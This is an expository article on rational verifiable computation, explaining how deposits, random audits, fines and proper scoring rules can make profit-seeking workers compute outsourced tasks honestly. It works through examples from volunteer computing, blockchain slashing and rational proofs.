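# Rational verifiable computation: paying self-interested workers to compute honestly

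## What problem do incentives solve when computation is outsourced?

A buyer who outsources a long computation usually lacks the machines or the time to repeat it, so they cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Rational verifiable computation is the study of how to set payments, deposits, checks and dispute rules so that a worker who cares only about profit earns the most by computing honestly. It draws on cryptography and on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

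Suppose a laboratory has a year of radio-telescope recordings, almost none of which contain an artificial signal, and pays a contractor to search each one. A contractor who reports "no signal" without running the search will be right nearly every time and will save the cost of the search. The laboratory could catch the contractor by running the search itself, but that is the work it paid to avoid. If the laboratory pays r per recording and each search costs the contractor c, honest work earns r − c, while an unchecked guess earns r. With r = 10 and c = 6, honest work earns 4 and guessing earns 10. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) uses a similar example, along with one in which a bank asks its users to check digital coins and the lazy answer is "valid".

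Some workers cheat even when they aren't paid. SETI@home, launched in May 1999, sent this kind of search to volunteers' home computers and rewarded them only with credit and a place on public leader boards. The project's retrospective, *SETI@home* (2025), lists volunteers who hacked their software to get credit for jobs they had not done among its sources of wrong results. In 2001 fewer than 1% of work units appeared to have been tampered with, yet the project's coordinator, David Anderson, told Biersdorfer (2001), in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, that in some months the project had used half of its resources to catch cheaters.

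The literature has several names for each party. The client pays for a computation, and the worker, also called the prover, contractor or solver, performs it. A verifier checks a worker's answer in the hope of payment and becomes a challenger if it disputes the answer. A referee settles the dispute. Designers assume that the referee decides correctly but can perform only small computations, so it cannot rerun the task. Some schemes merge these roles. Belenkiy and colleagues, for example, let the client settle disagreements by redoing the job. Workers may also distrust the client, who could refuse to pay after the job is finished. *Payments for Outsourced Computations* addresses both this problem and cheating by workers.

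### Honest, malicious and rational workers

A designer's options depend on how they assume the worker will behave. An honest worker follows instructions whatever they cost, so the client needs protection only against accidents, such as an overheated processor or a software bug.

A malicious worker may do anything, including losing money to spoil the result. Computer scientists call such behaviour Byzantine. A scheme that tolerates it gives a very strong guarantee, but requires either a cryptographic proof of each answer or a limit on how many participants misbehave. Schemes that rely on such a limit typically need at least two thirds of the participants to act correctly.

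A rational worker chooses the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. The designer can therefore leave cheating possible, as long as it loses money. This lets the designer check work only occasionally and rely on far fewer naturally honest participants. Belenkiy and colleagues limit the damage from malicious workers when only 1% to 10% of workers are dependably honest.

Real populations are mixed. Aiyer and colleagues combined the three types in the Byzantine–altruistic–rational model, where "altruistic" means honest. A rational participant in this model usually calculates its payoff by assuming that the Byzantine participants will act as harmfully as they can, according to *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic security models.

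Assuming that workers are rational is weaker than assuming they are honest, but it can still be wrong. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) counts an agent as rational only if it maximises its direct payoff from the game. A worker who has bet on the wrong result or taken a rival's bribe is maximising something else, so the designer's calculations no longer apply to that worker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats the need to model what dishonest participants want as the main drawback of game-theoretic checking. Profit-seekers may also ignore very small differences in pay, so *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) measures a scheme's strength by its utility gap, the smallest payment a worker loses by giving a wrong answer.

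### Validity proofs and majority votes

Two older solutions to the client's problem need no theory of what workers want. One is the validity proof, a short cryptographic proof that a given program produces the stated output on a given input, which the client can check without rerunning the program. Walfish and Blumberg describe the usual construction in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. The worker records a transcript of the value at every step of the computation. Reading it all would take the client as long as the computation did, so the worker encodes it as a longer string that lets the client detect an invalid transcript by checking a few randomly chosen places. A worker who knew those places in advance could tailor the string to them, so some protocols make the worker commit to the string before the client chooses, and others encrypt the client's questions.

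A proof system needs soundness, meaning that a dishonest worker has only a negligible chance of convincing the client of a false statement, and completeness, meaning that an honest worker can always convince the client of a true one. Both properties hold whatever the worker's motives, but they depend on correct software. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) shows that because a proof for a modern general-purpose system covers the compiled program, a compiler error can yield a valid proof of a computation that the programmer never wrote. Of 88 known compiler bugs, 48 made test programs produce wrong outputs on SP1, a widely used system of this kind. Existing programs rarely trigger such bugs by accident, but an attacker who contributes code can do so deliberately. In September 2026 the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal because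 the proof software it relied on had a bug, although Payy's own code was correct. For most clients, the larger obstacle is that producing a proof takes much more computing than the task itself.

The other solution is majority voting, in which the client gives the same task to several workers and accepts the result that most of them return. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) state in *Game of Coding* that for this to work, honest workers must outnumber dishonest ones by at least one. BOINC, the volunteer-computing platform that SETI@home adopted in 2005, runs each job on two unrelated computers and adds a third if they disagree, continuing until enough results match. The pulsar search described in *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) at first required three matching results, and later two, from computers with different owners. Because processors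 round numbers differently, SETI@home counted results as matching if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz of each other and their signal powers within 1%.

Voting works when workers' errors are independent, but lazy workers' errors are not, because they can all make the same guess. Two contractors who both report "no signal" without doing the work will agree. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) acknowledges this problem for tasks that usually have the same answer, such as testing whether numbers are prime, because a cheat who always returned the common answer would usually get credit. He proposes making the program also output values that depend on its intermediate results, which a guesser cannot supply.

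### What a trusted third party does

Many schemes use a trusted third party when proofs take too much computation and voting is unsafe. This is an outsider whom everyone expects to follow the rules whatever its incentives. The term "trusted third party" covers five separate jobs.

- Recomputing the task. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, have two cloud companies compute the same task and keep an outsider in reserve for when something looks wrong. An outsider who must rerun the task needs enough computing power to do so.
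- Settling disputes. *The Scalability of Trustless Trust* (2018) divides this job between an arbiter, who enforces the procedure, and a judge, who reaches the verdict.
- Holding and releasing money. The bank in *Payments for Outsourced Computations* does nothing else. It issues payment tokens, the client hides them inside jobs, and a worker can extract a token only by finishing the job.
- Supplying randomness. Someone has to choose which answers to check and which workers receive which task. A worker who can predict the choice will cheat on the rest.
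- Establishing identity. Someone has to certify that two accounts belong to two different people.

A scheme that removes the outsider from one of these jobs may still rely on one for the others. A bank can hold the deposits without any computing power, and a judge who can recompute anything may be a poor choice to hold them. Readers can test a claim that a scheme needs no trusted third party by checking who does each of the five jobs.

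### Payoffs and equilibria

An action's expected payoff is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If a guess earns 10 nine times in ten and loses 20 the other time, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A rational worker who would earn 4 by computing will guess.

With several workers, each one's payoff depends on what the others do. Suppose two workers are each paid 10 for a task that costs each of them 6 to compute. The client redoes the task only if their answers differ. It then fines whoever was wrong 20 and pays that worker nothing. Assume guesses are wrong and two guessers give the same wrong answer. One worker's payoffs are then as follows.

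| This worker's choice | The other computes | The other guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 | 4 |
| Guess | −20 | 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This game has two equilibria, one where both workers compute and one where both guess. Switching alone lowers a worker's payoff from 4 to −20 in the first and from 10 to 4 in the second. Belenkiy and colleagues found the same two outcomes in their model and proposed a bounty for a worker who exposes another's wrong answer. A bounty of 8 raises the top right entry, the payoff for computing while the other worker guesses, from 4 to 12. Computing is then a dominant strategy, because it pays more whatever the other worker does.

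Honesty is better secured as a dominant strategy than as a Nash equilibrium, because a worker can then see that honesty is their best choice without predicting what anyone else will do. A game whose only equilibrium is honest gives a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, but a stronger one than a game that may also have dishonest equilibria. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) aim for this intermediate guarantee in *Outsourcing Computation*. Dong and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium. It requires each player's choice to be the best one at every point in the game, given what that player believes has happened so far. This excludes Nash equilibria that rest on threats a player would not carry out when the time came.

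### Deposits, hashes and ledgers

The fine of 20 in the table doesn't deter a worker who can leave without paying it. A deposit does, because the worker locks up an amount D before starting and loses some or all of it if found to have cheated, which is called slashing. But deposits also exclude honest workers who have no capital. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for running AI models on strangers' machines, avoids requiring capital in advance by letting a worker's collateral grow as it does more work.

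Settling a dispute requires evidence that nobody can alter afterwards. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and it is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A worker can therefore commit to an answer by publishing its hash and revealing the answer later, when anyone can recompute the hash and compare. An onlooker could discover a yes-or-no answer early by hashing both possibilities, so the worker adds a long random number to the answer before hashing.

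A Merkle tree extends this to many values. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues give an example with four intermediate results, z₁ to z₄, and a hash function h. The worker computes a = h(h(z₁), h(z₂)) and b = h(h(z₃), h(z₄)), and publishes only the root, h(a, b). To show later that the third value was z₃, the worker sends z₃, h(z₄) and a. The checker hashes z₃, combines the result with h(z₄) to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the published root. Any change to z₃ would change the root. For about a million values, the worker needs to send only 20 hashes along with the value. This proves which value the worker committed to, but not that the value is correct.

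A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions that many computers copy and extend under common rules. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that can receive money and pay it out as its code directs. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural networks, uses one to hold deposits from a worker and a challenger and to slash the loser's deposit automatically. The contract takes over the bank's job. It can also act as referee, but its computing power is limited. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues estimate that, because so many machines must agree, the whole network has roughly the computing power of one desktop computer. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses the network only to check, one small step at a time, that the worker and challenger follow the rules of their dispute.

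Open ledgers make it harder to ensure that workers are different people, since anyone can open as many accounts as they like. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Suppose nine honest workers have one account each and a tenth person has 91. If the client picks two accounts at random, both belong to that person about 83% of the time. The bounty also fails, because two matching guesses earn their common owner 20, while honest work, done once and submitted twice, earns 14. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. Requiring a deposit for each account makes the attack more expensive, but an attacker who escapes detection gets every deposit back.

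### From volunteers to blockchains

Research on these schemes began with volunteer computing. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) hid "ringers", results the client already knew, among the data to expose workers who skipped the job. Golle and Stubblebine, in *Distributed Computing with Payout*, built a security framework on the assumption that participants want financial gain. Belenkiy and colleagues then worked out how large rewards and fines must be when the client checks only some answers. Azar and Micali introduced rational proofs, which use a payment formula that rewards the worker most for giving the right answer. After the launch of Ethereum, a blockchain with smart contracts, Jain, Dong and their colleagues designed schemes that held deposits on it, and TrueBit set out to pay strangers to look for errors.

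## Can random checks and fines keep a single worker honest?

A client with one worker can recompute a few randomly chosen tasks and punish wrong answers. Let p be the probability that the client audits a task and q the probability that a free guess is right. As before, r is the worker's reward, c its cost of computing and D its deposit. Assume for now that audits are always correct, and that the worker loses both reward and deposit if an audit finds a wrong answer.

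Honest work earns r − c. A guesser earns r unless the guess is wrong and the client audits it, which happens with probability p(1 − q) and costs the guesser r + D. Guessing therefore earns r − p(1 − q)(r + D) on average, and honesty pays at least as well when

p(1 − q)(r + D) ≥ c.

The left side is the expected penalty for guessing and the right side is the cost that guessing saves.

If c = 10, r = 12 and q = 0.5, no audit rate is high enough without a deposit, because even auditing every task imposes an expected penalty of only 6, which is less than c. A deposit of 988 raises the amount at stake to 1,000, so an audit rate of 2% is enough (0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10). At exactly 2% the worker is indifferent, so a careful client audits slightly more often. The table gives the lowest sufficient audit rate for other deposits and guesses.

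| Deposit | Guess never right | Guess right half the time | Guess right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | none | none |
| 88 | 10% | 20% | none |
| 188 | 5% | 10% | none |
| 988 | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| 9,988 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |

In the last column, which resembles the radio-signal search, the client must still audit everything even when the deposit is almost a hundred times the cost of the job.

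### Poor workers, costly capital and mistaken audits

A worker cannot lose more than it has, which economists call limited liability. If the worker has no deposit to offer, the client can raise the reward instead, since a worker caught cheating forfeits it. This quickly becomes expensive. With q = 0.5 and an audit rate of 10%, the client would have to pay 200 for a job that costs the worker 10.

Workers who do have capital could earn a return on it elsewhere. At 5% a year, locking up 988 for 30 days costs about 4.06, about twice the worker's profit of 2, so the worker would refuse the job. A smaller deposit with more audits can cost less overall. If each audit costs 10, a deposit of 988 with 2% audits costs the two parties 4.26 per task, while a deposit of 209 with 9% audits costs about 1.76. *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing* (Liu, Ma and Zhang,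 2021) studies a cloud company that must divide a limited fund among deposits for many clients' tasks. A larger deposit on a task lets its client audit less and spend more of the same budget on the company's wage.

Withheld pay can replace the deposit. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* uses the worker's unpaid earnings as collateral, and the required audit rate falls in inverse proportion as they grow. Suppose a worker does 100 tasks a day at 12 each and is paid after ten days, so that it has 12,000 at stake. With c = 10 and q = 0.5, the client needs to audit only one task in 600, or one every six days. A worker doing 1,000 tasks a day has ten times as much at stake, so it too needs one audit every six days. No audit rate can deter a newcomer from cheating on its first task, when it has only 12 at stake, and its tenth task still needs an audit rate of 17%.

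Audits can also err. Suppose an audit misses a wrong answer with probability m and condemns a right one with probability f. The condition for honesty becomes

p(1 − q)(1 − m − f)(r + D) ≥ c.

If audits sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an honest worker, the client can compensate with more audits or a larger deposit. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing companies that run language models, gives an example in which an audit detects only 1% of bad responses but never accuses falsely. About 3,000 such audits have a 95% chance of catching a company that cheats on a tenth of its requests, no matter how many requests it handles.

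False alarms are harder to fix, because honest workers are fined for them. *TAO* requires the reward to cover the cost of computing plus the expected loss from wrongful slashing. At the lowest audit rate that deters guessing, that loss is fc/((1 − q)(1 − m − f)). This expression contains neither p nor D, so the client cannot reduce the loss by changing the deposit. In the running example, with no misses, false alarms eliminate the worker's profit of 2 once f reaches about 9%. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* similarly concludes that withholding pay for longer cannot fix an audit whose ratio of false alarms to detections is too high.

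### Fines, checking rates and lucky guesses

Belenkiy and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2008 for a client who keeps an account for each worker, adding rewards and deducting fines. The client gives jobs only to workers whose balance could cover the fine. A fine that is large relative to the reward therefore shuts out newcomers, but reducing it means the client has to check more often.

Their client does not know what computing costs each worker, so they set the fine high enough that a guesser earns nothing on average, whatever its costs. The condition is p(1 − q)(r + D) ≥ r, where D is the fine. This is stricter than the basic condition because the reward exceeds the cost of computing. In the running example, it raises the required audit rate from 2% to 2.4%.

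If the client catches half of all cheating attempts, the fine must equal the reward. If it catches 10%, the fine must be 9 times the reward, and if it catches 1%, 99 times. The fine must be much larger when the answer is predictable. If a guess is right 99% of the time and the client audits 10% of answers, it catches one guesser in a thousand, so the fine must be 999 times the reward.

Belenkiy and colleagues' remedy resembles the one Anderson later proposed for BOINC. The worker hashes a record of the computation's state after every step and sends the hash with the result, and an auditor repeats the job and compares both. David Molnar had suggested such hashes for SETI@home in 2000. Belenkiy and colleagues proved how the hashes affect the fine needed, assuming that a worker who spends a given fraction of the full cost has at most about that probability of getting the intermediate states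 right. If the auditor checks 10% of jobs, a fine of 10 times the reward is then enough to keep the worker honest, however predictable the answer.

The method needs a computation that gives identical intermediate states every time it runs. If the program uses random numbers, the client must supply the seed that generates them. The rounding differences that SETI@home tolerated are a more serious problem here, because one changed digit produces a different hash and makes an honest worker look like a cheat.

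Larger fines also limit malicious workers, who must earn enough from correct jobs to keep their balances above zero. With 10% audits, a fine of 50 times the reward and no lucky guesses, a malicious worker can give wrong answers on at most about 20% of jobs. If 5% of workers are malicious, the client accepts wrong results on fewer than 1% of jobs.

### The cheapest enforceable contract

A large enough fine would deter any worker, but no court could collect it. *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation* (Pham, Khouzani and Cid, 2014) therefore caps the fine, and this cap may be zero if the client can only refuse payment. The paper also limits the reward to what the client can afford and the share of tasks audited to what the client can manage. It assumes that the worker is lazy but not malicious, that audits are perfect, and that both sides care only about average payoffs. The client looks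 for the contract that minimises the reward plus the expected cost of auditing.

The best contract always sets the fine as high as allowed, because a fine that deters cheating costs the client nothing. If audits are cheap, the client pays the lowest reward the worker will accept and audits as often as needed to keep the worker honest. It raises the reward only when it cannot audit any more often. If audits are expensive, it raises the reward sooner and audits less.

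If the client in the running example can audit at most 10% of tasks, the reward and fine must total at least 200. If the fine cannot exceed 100, the client must offer a reward of at least 100, and if it cannot afford that, no contract secures honest work. A contract designed for workers who are indifferent to risk also keeps risk-averse workers honest, because cheating is a gamble. Pham and colleagues prove that a client with enough machines to redo every task spends the least by outsourcing either everything or nothing.

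They also found that the client can save money by paying different amounts for audited and unaudited work. Suppose hashes rule out lucky guesses, the worker has no deposit and the client audits 10% of tasks. A uniform reward would have to be 100 per task. If the client instead pays 100 for each answer that passes an audit and nothing for the rest, an honest worker receives 10 per task on average, which just covers its cost, and a cheat receives nothing. This cuts the average payment by 90%, but the client now saves 100 whenever it skips an audit, so the worker has to trust the client to audit as often as it promised.

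### Repeated cheating against a shrinking deposit

The basic condition treats each task as if it were the only one. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, examine services where workers run AI models for strangers and many tasks rely on the same deposit. Each time a worker is caught cheating, it loses only a share s of the remaining deposit. It is paid on delivery, before any audit, and keeps the payment even if caught. Here c is the cost the worker saves by cheating, for instance by running a smaller model than promised, and an audit always detects the substitution. The one-shot condition is psD ≥ c.

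Now suppose the worker cheats in every round. It saves c each time, but its deposit shrinks, so later offences cost it less. After t rounds the expected deposit is D(1 − ps)ᵗ, and the expected penalty in the next round is psD(1 − ps)ᵗ. Let δ be the probability that the worker is still in business in the next round, reduced slightly for the cost of capital. The total savings are worth c/(1 − δ), and the total penalties are worth psD/(1 − δ(1 − ps)). Permanent cheating is therefore unprofitable only if

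psD ≥ c × (1 + δps/(1 − δ)).

Dividing both sides by ps gives D ≥ c/(ps) + δc/(1 − δ). The first term is the deposit that the one-shot condition requires, and the second is everything the worker expects to save by cheating in later rounds. The deposit must cover those later savings too, because a worker who never adds to its deposit can't lose more than D in total, however long it cheats.

For p = 1%, s = 20% and δ = 0.95, the multiplier in brackets is about 1.038. With c = 10, the minimum deposit rises from 5,000 to 5,190. The correction is small because the worker expects to stay for only about 20 rounds. A worker who expects to do 10,000 tasks, each counted as a round, would need about 21 times the one-shot deposit.

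Shang and colleagues estimate that permanent cheating would add between 1.5% and 8% to a worker's income at three existing services, but these figures look too high. For Sertn, one of the three, their formula gives 0.14% to 0.24%, not the printed 1.5% to 2.5%. The formula also assumes that deposits only just meet the one-shot condition. With 1% audits, 20% slashing and a saving worth a quarter of the reward, their corrected condition requires a deposit of about 130 times the reward. The daily exit rates they report imply a higher δ than the one they use, but correcting for this raises the requirement only to about 175 times. They put actual deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward, which would make permanent cheating lose money. The one-shot condition is flawed, but their figures don't show that workers at these services can profit from the flaw.

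Under their remedy, the service audits a worker more often when its answers or response times look suspicious, takes a larger share of the deposit from a worker with a bad record, and keeps the deposit at risk for a period after the worker asks to leave. In simulations, this cut the profit from cheating and then leaving from 13.5% of honest income to 9.3%, and the profit from the best constant rate of cheating from 13.6% to 6.2%. Cheating was still profitable in these runs, partly because the researchers had deliberately set the initial share of the deposit taken at only 10%. At 30%, neither strategy made a profit. The remedy depends on suspicious signals, so it loses its advantage if the service can't distinguish a cheaper model from the promised one.

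Confiscating the whole deposit and expelling the worker at the first offence closes the gap. A worker caught cheating loses its deposit D and its future profit from honest work, V = δ(r − c)/(1 − δ), so honesty pays when p(D + V) ≥ c. The one-shot condition, pD ≥ c, is more than enough, provided that an expelled worker cannot return without a new deposit. In the simulations, full confiscation left strategic cheats 84% to 87% worse off than honest workers. But it is harsh when audits err. If the service audits 1% of tasks and 1% of those audits raise a false alarm, an honest worker has a 63% chance of losing its entire deposit within 10,000 tasks.

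Compulsory topping-up, which Shang and colleagues do not consider, also closes the gap. Under this rule, a worker must restore its deposit to D after each penalty before it can take another task. Every new offence then carries the full expected penalty of psD, so the one-shot condition holds in every round. A worker who refuses to pay must leave and give up its future profit. Rejoining under a new name doesn't help, because the new account needs a full deposit too. The rule is also gentler, because a false alarm costs an honest worker sD rather than D.

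The service must demand the top-up after the first detected offence. Expelling workers only when their deposits fall to between 1% and 10% of the original amount leaves the gap almost unchanged, because a deposit falls that far only after 9 to 44 detected offences, as Shang and colleagues calculate.

### Who performs the audit

A client that does its own audits needs enough computing power to repeat some of the work, and the worker needs a reason to trust its verdicts. If the client keeps confiscated deposits, it can profit by declaring a right answer wrong. If its workers all seem honest, it can save money by secretly stopping the audits, and workers who suspect this will start to cheat. Workers cannot easily check the audit rate. Pham and colleagues point out that a worker learns little from one unaudited task about whether the rate is 30% or 60%.

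Pham (2015), in *Applications of Game Theory in Information Security*, describes how a client can prove that it audited a task. The worker commits to its result, including the intermediate states, without revealing it. The client commits to its own result if it audited the task, and to a random string if it did not. Both then reveal what they committed to. A match shows that the client did the computation, since it could not have guessed all the intermediate states. Pham and colleagues fix the audit rate by having two workers each contribute a secret random number. The two numbers together determine whether the client must audit, and the workers learn the outcome only after returning their results. A client that departs from the plan pays a penalty. Both procedures need a court to enforce the contract and a trusted party to set up the commitment scheme.

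In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the client instead pays a trusted third party to recompute a random selection of tasks. The worker's deposit must at least cover the third party's fee, so that a client who catches a cheat gets its money back. At a fee of 10 and an audit rate of 2%, this adds only 0.2 to the average cost of a task. *EigenAI* (2026) replaces the third party with a committee whose members also have deposits. At least two thirds of the committee must agree on a verdict, and the worker's slashed deposit pays the challengers and the committee.

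An auditor paid a flat fee is tempted, like the worker, to skip the computation. If 99% of answers are right, it can approve them all without recomputing any and be wrong on only about one task in a hundred. The client must either trust the auditor or pay it in a way that rewards careful checking.

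## Can a payment formula draw out the right answer without repeating the work?

For some problems, a quick test can replace an audit. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) calculate the worker's payment from its answer and one random test, so that the right answer earns the most on average. The client never learns whether the answer was right, but trusts it because any other answer would have lowered the worker's expected payment.

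### Paying for a count

Suppose a client has a logical formula with n variables, each either true or false, and wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ possible settings make the formula true. Counting them can take a very long time, since even 20 variables have about a million settings, but testing a single setting is quick.

The worker reports x, the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula. The client then picks one setting at random and evaluates the formula, recording b = 1 if it is true and b = 0 if it is false. The worker receives

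1 − (x − b)².

Let f be the true fraction. The test gives b = 1 with probability f, so the expected payment is

f(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − f)(1 − x²) = 1 − f(1 − f) − (x − f)².

The worker's report affects only the last term, (x − f)², which is the amount a worker loses on average by reporting falsely. If 30% of settings satisfy the formula, the worker earns an average of 0.79 by reporting the truth, 0.75 by reporting 50% and 0.70 by reporting zero.

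The square is essential. If the client paid 1 − |x − b| instead, a worker who knew that f was 0.3 would earn 0.58 on average by reporting 0.3 but 0.70 by reporting 0.

Economists call a formula like this a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters maximise their expected payment only by reporting what they believe. Brier proposed the squared rule in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Azar and Micali saw that a count can be treated as a forecast, because f is also the probability that the client's random test will succeed. Their payment is twice the one above. They avoided the well-known logarithmic rule because a worker could owe the client an unlimited sum.

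The worker sends only the answer, so it can keep its methods secret. Azar (2014), in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*, suggests that the owner of an unpublished algorithm could sell its results this way.

### What a wrong answer costs

With 20 variables, a count that is off by one changes x by 2⁻²⁰ and costs the worker 2⁻⁴⁰ (about 9 × 10⁻¹³) of the maximum payment. If the maximum were a million dollars, the mistake would cost less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

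Azar and Micali give their worker unlimited computing power, so the cost of computing, c, does not enter their analysis. A real worker compares that cost with what computing would earn. Suppose it has not done the count, and its beliefs about f have mean μ and variance σ². Its best report is μ, which costs it (μ − f)² relative to the truth. On average, that loss is σ². If the client multiplies all payments by R, computing f exactly earns the worker an extra Rσ², so it will do the work only if

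R ≥ c/σ².

If a worker considers every value of f equally likely, the variance of f is 1/12. When c = 10 and the only alternative to a full count is a guess, R = 120 is enough. But a worker can also stop partway through the count. Suppose it has tested all the settings but one, and the last setting has an even chance of satisfying the formula. Testing that setting costs c/2ⁿ, while skipping it leaves a variance of only 1/(4 × 4ⁿ). To make the last test worthwhile, R must be at least 4c × 2ⁿ, which is about 42 million for a 20-variable formula with c = 10.

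The formula also pays idle workers, because a report of 50% earns 0.75R whatever the test shows. With R = 120, an idle worker collects 90, while an honest one collects 100 on average for work that costs it 10. The client can subtract 90 from every payment without changing the incentives, which lowers the average payment for honest work to 10. But a worker who reports 100% would then owe the client 90 if the test failed, so this version needs a deposit.

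The utility gap measures this weakness. When the maximum payment is 1, the gap is the highest expected payment minus the highest a worker can expect while leaving the client with a wrong answer. For an exact count over n variables, it is 4⁻ⁿ. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* uses the reciprocal, so a "utility gap of u" in that paper means that a wrong answer costs the worker at least 1/u in expected payment, and a smaller u gives a stronger incentive.

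When the client checks very little, the gap between the pay for a right answer and a wrong one can be small. Suppose the client wants to know whether a file of n bits contains an odd number of ones. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2024), in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, explain that no ordinary proof can convince a client who reads only part of the file, because changing one unread bit would change the answer. A payment formula avoids this problem by having the worker report the number of ones, while the client reads one random bit and pays by the squared rule. A wrong count then costs the worker at least 1/n² of the maximum payment. For a million-bit file that is a trillionth, so the client would have to offer a trillion dollars to make every wrong count cost at least one dollar.

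### Which problems a client can settle this way

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. They call a quantity polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. Azar and Micali proved that one round, in which the worker sends one message and the client replies, is enough for every problem in the class #P. Each problem in #P involves counting the solutions to another problem, one whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

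More rounds let the client settle harder questions. Suppose that evaluating one random case requires a count. The client first asks the worker for this inner count, uses it to find b, and then pays for the outer count. The worker might lie about the inner count to make b match its outer report. To prevent this, Azar and Micali multiply each successive payment by Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the least that a lie can cost in a single question. All the later payments then add up to less than Δ, so the worker can never earn back what a lie loses. With the gap from the 20-variable example, each payment is about a trillionth of the one before.

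Azar also studied clients who have only logarithmic time, which is too little to read the whole input, though they can look up chosen positions in it. He required the budget to be polynomial even when every wrong answer costs the worker at least $1,000. One class of problems he studied involves threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. The worker reports how many of the final gate's inputs are 1, and the client picks one of those inputs at random to test the report. That input usually comes from another gate, so the client asks about that gate next, and continues until it reaches a bit of the original data.

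The table gives the classes that these protocols cover exactly. The first row comes from Musatov and Potapov's *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023), the next two from Azar and Micali, and the rest from Azar. A "yes" answer to an NP question has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. MA questions are similar, but the check can use randomness. The sign ∥ means that the questions must all be fixed before any is answered.

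| Client's time and protocol | Class | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial; one round, with a message of order log n bits | PP | Whether at least half of all candidates pass a quick test |
| Polynomial; any constant number of rounds | CH, the counting hierarchy | The same, but the test may itself be such a question, nested to a fixed depth |
| Polynomial; polynomially many rounds | PSPACE | Anything solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
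| Logarithmic; constant number of rounds, order log n bits, polynomial budget | Uniform TC⁰ | Anything that a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can compute, such as integer division |
| Logarithmic; one round, polynomial budget | P^∥NP | Anything solvable in polynomial time with one batch of NP questions, such as finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network |
| Polynomial; one round, polynomial budget | P^∥MA | The same with one batch of MA questions |

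Ordinary interactive proofs, in which the client questions a worker who may be malicious, can also handle every problem in PSPACE if they have polynomially many rounds. Payments therefore don't let a client learn more from one worker when rounds are plentiful, but they reduce the number of rounds needed. Musatov and Potapov explain that with a constant number of rounds, ordinary proofs cover only problems near the bottom of the counting hierarchy, while rational proofs cover all of it.

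The last row also shows that the tiny gap in the counting example isn't specific to Brier's rule. Under standard assumptions, #P lies beyond P^∥MA, so Azar concludes that any rational proof for it needs an exponential budget. *Efficient Rational Proofs* describes a similar trade-off for one-round protocols where the client has only logarithmic memory and randomness. If a wrong answer must cost the worker at least 1/u, such protocols solve exactly the problems that need on the order of u NP questions, asked in one batch. A client who wants a penalty that doesn't shrink as the problem grows is therefore limited to problems that need only a constant number of questions.

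### Adding cryptography

Most outsourced jobs belong to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. For these, Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald introduced rational arguments. These assume that the worker, like the client, has limited computing power, so the client can use cryptography that the worker cannot break. In 2014 they built two-message rational arguments for NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth, and in 2016 they extended them to all of P. In both cases, the client's work grows more slowly than the length of the input.

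The second result relies on rational sumchecks. A classical sumcheck lets a client verify the sum of a polynomial's values over an enormous number of points by handling one variable at a time. It is efficient only if the polynomial has a low degree in each variable. Earlier schemes for checking computations met this condition in every step except one, which involved the input itself and took most of the client's time. Guo and colleagues replaced that step with a rational sumcheck, which pays the worker by a scoring rule and also works for high degrees.

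The 2016 scheme makes the worker's job much longer and depends on fully homomorphic encryption, a computationally intensive technique for computing on encrypted data. Campanelli and colleagues judge the scheme impractical and offer what they describe as the first practical rational argument for P. They start from a modern validity proof, which encodes the program, its input and the worker's intermediate values as polynomials. The worker commits cryptographically only to the intermediate values. When the client needs to evaluate a polynomial that encodes the program or the input, the worker supplies the value, and a rational proof gives the worker an incentive to report it accurately. For a computation of T steps, the worker's time grows as T log T, while the client's time and the number of messages grow only with log n.

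### Many bad answers instead of one good one

Campanelli and Gennaro had earlier found a flaw in rational proofs that appears when a client has many tasks. The original definition compares the payments for a right and a wrong answer to the same task, but a worker who doesn't compute has time for other tasks. In the counting example, an honest worker earns at most 1 for a long computation, while a worker who reports 50% without computing earns 0.75 immediately, and 1.5 from two tasks. Multiplying the payments by R doesn't help, because it raises both incomes by the same factor.

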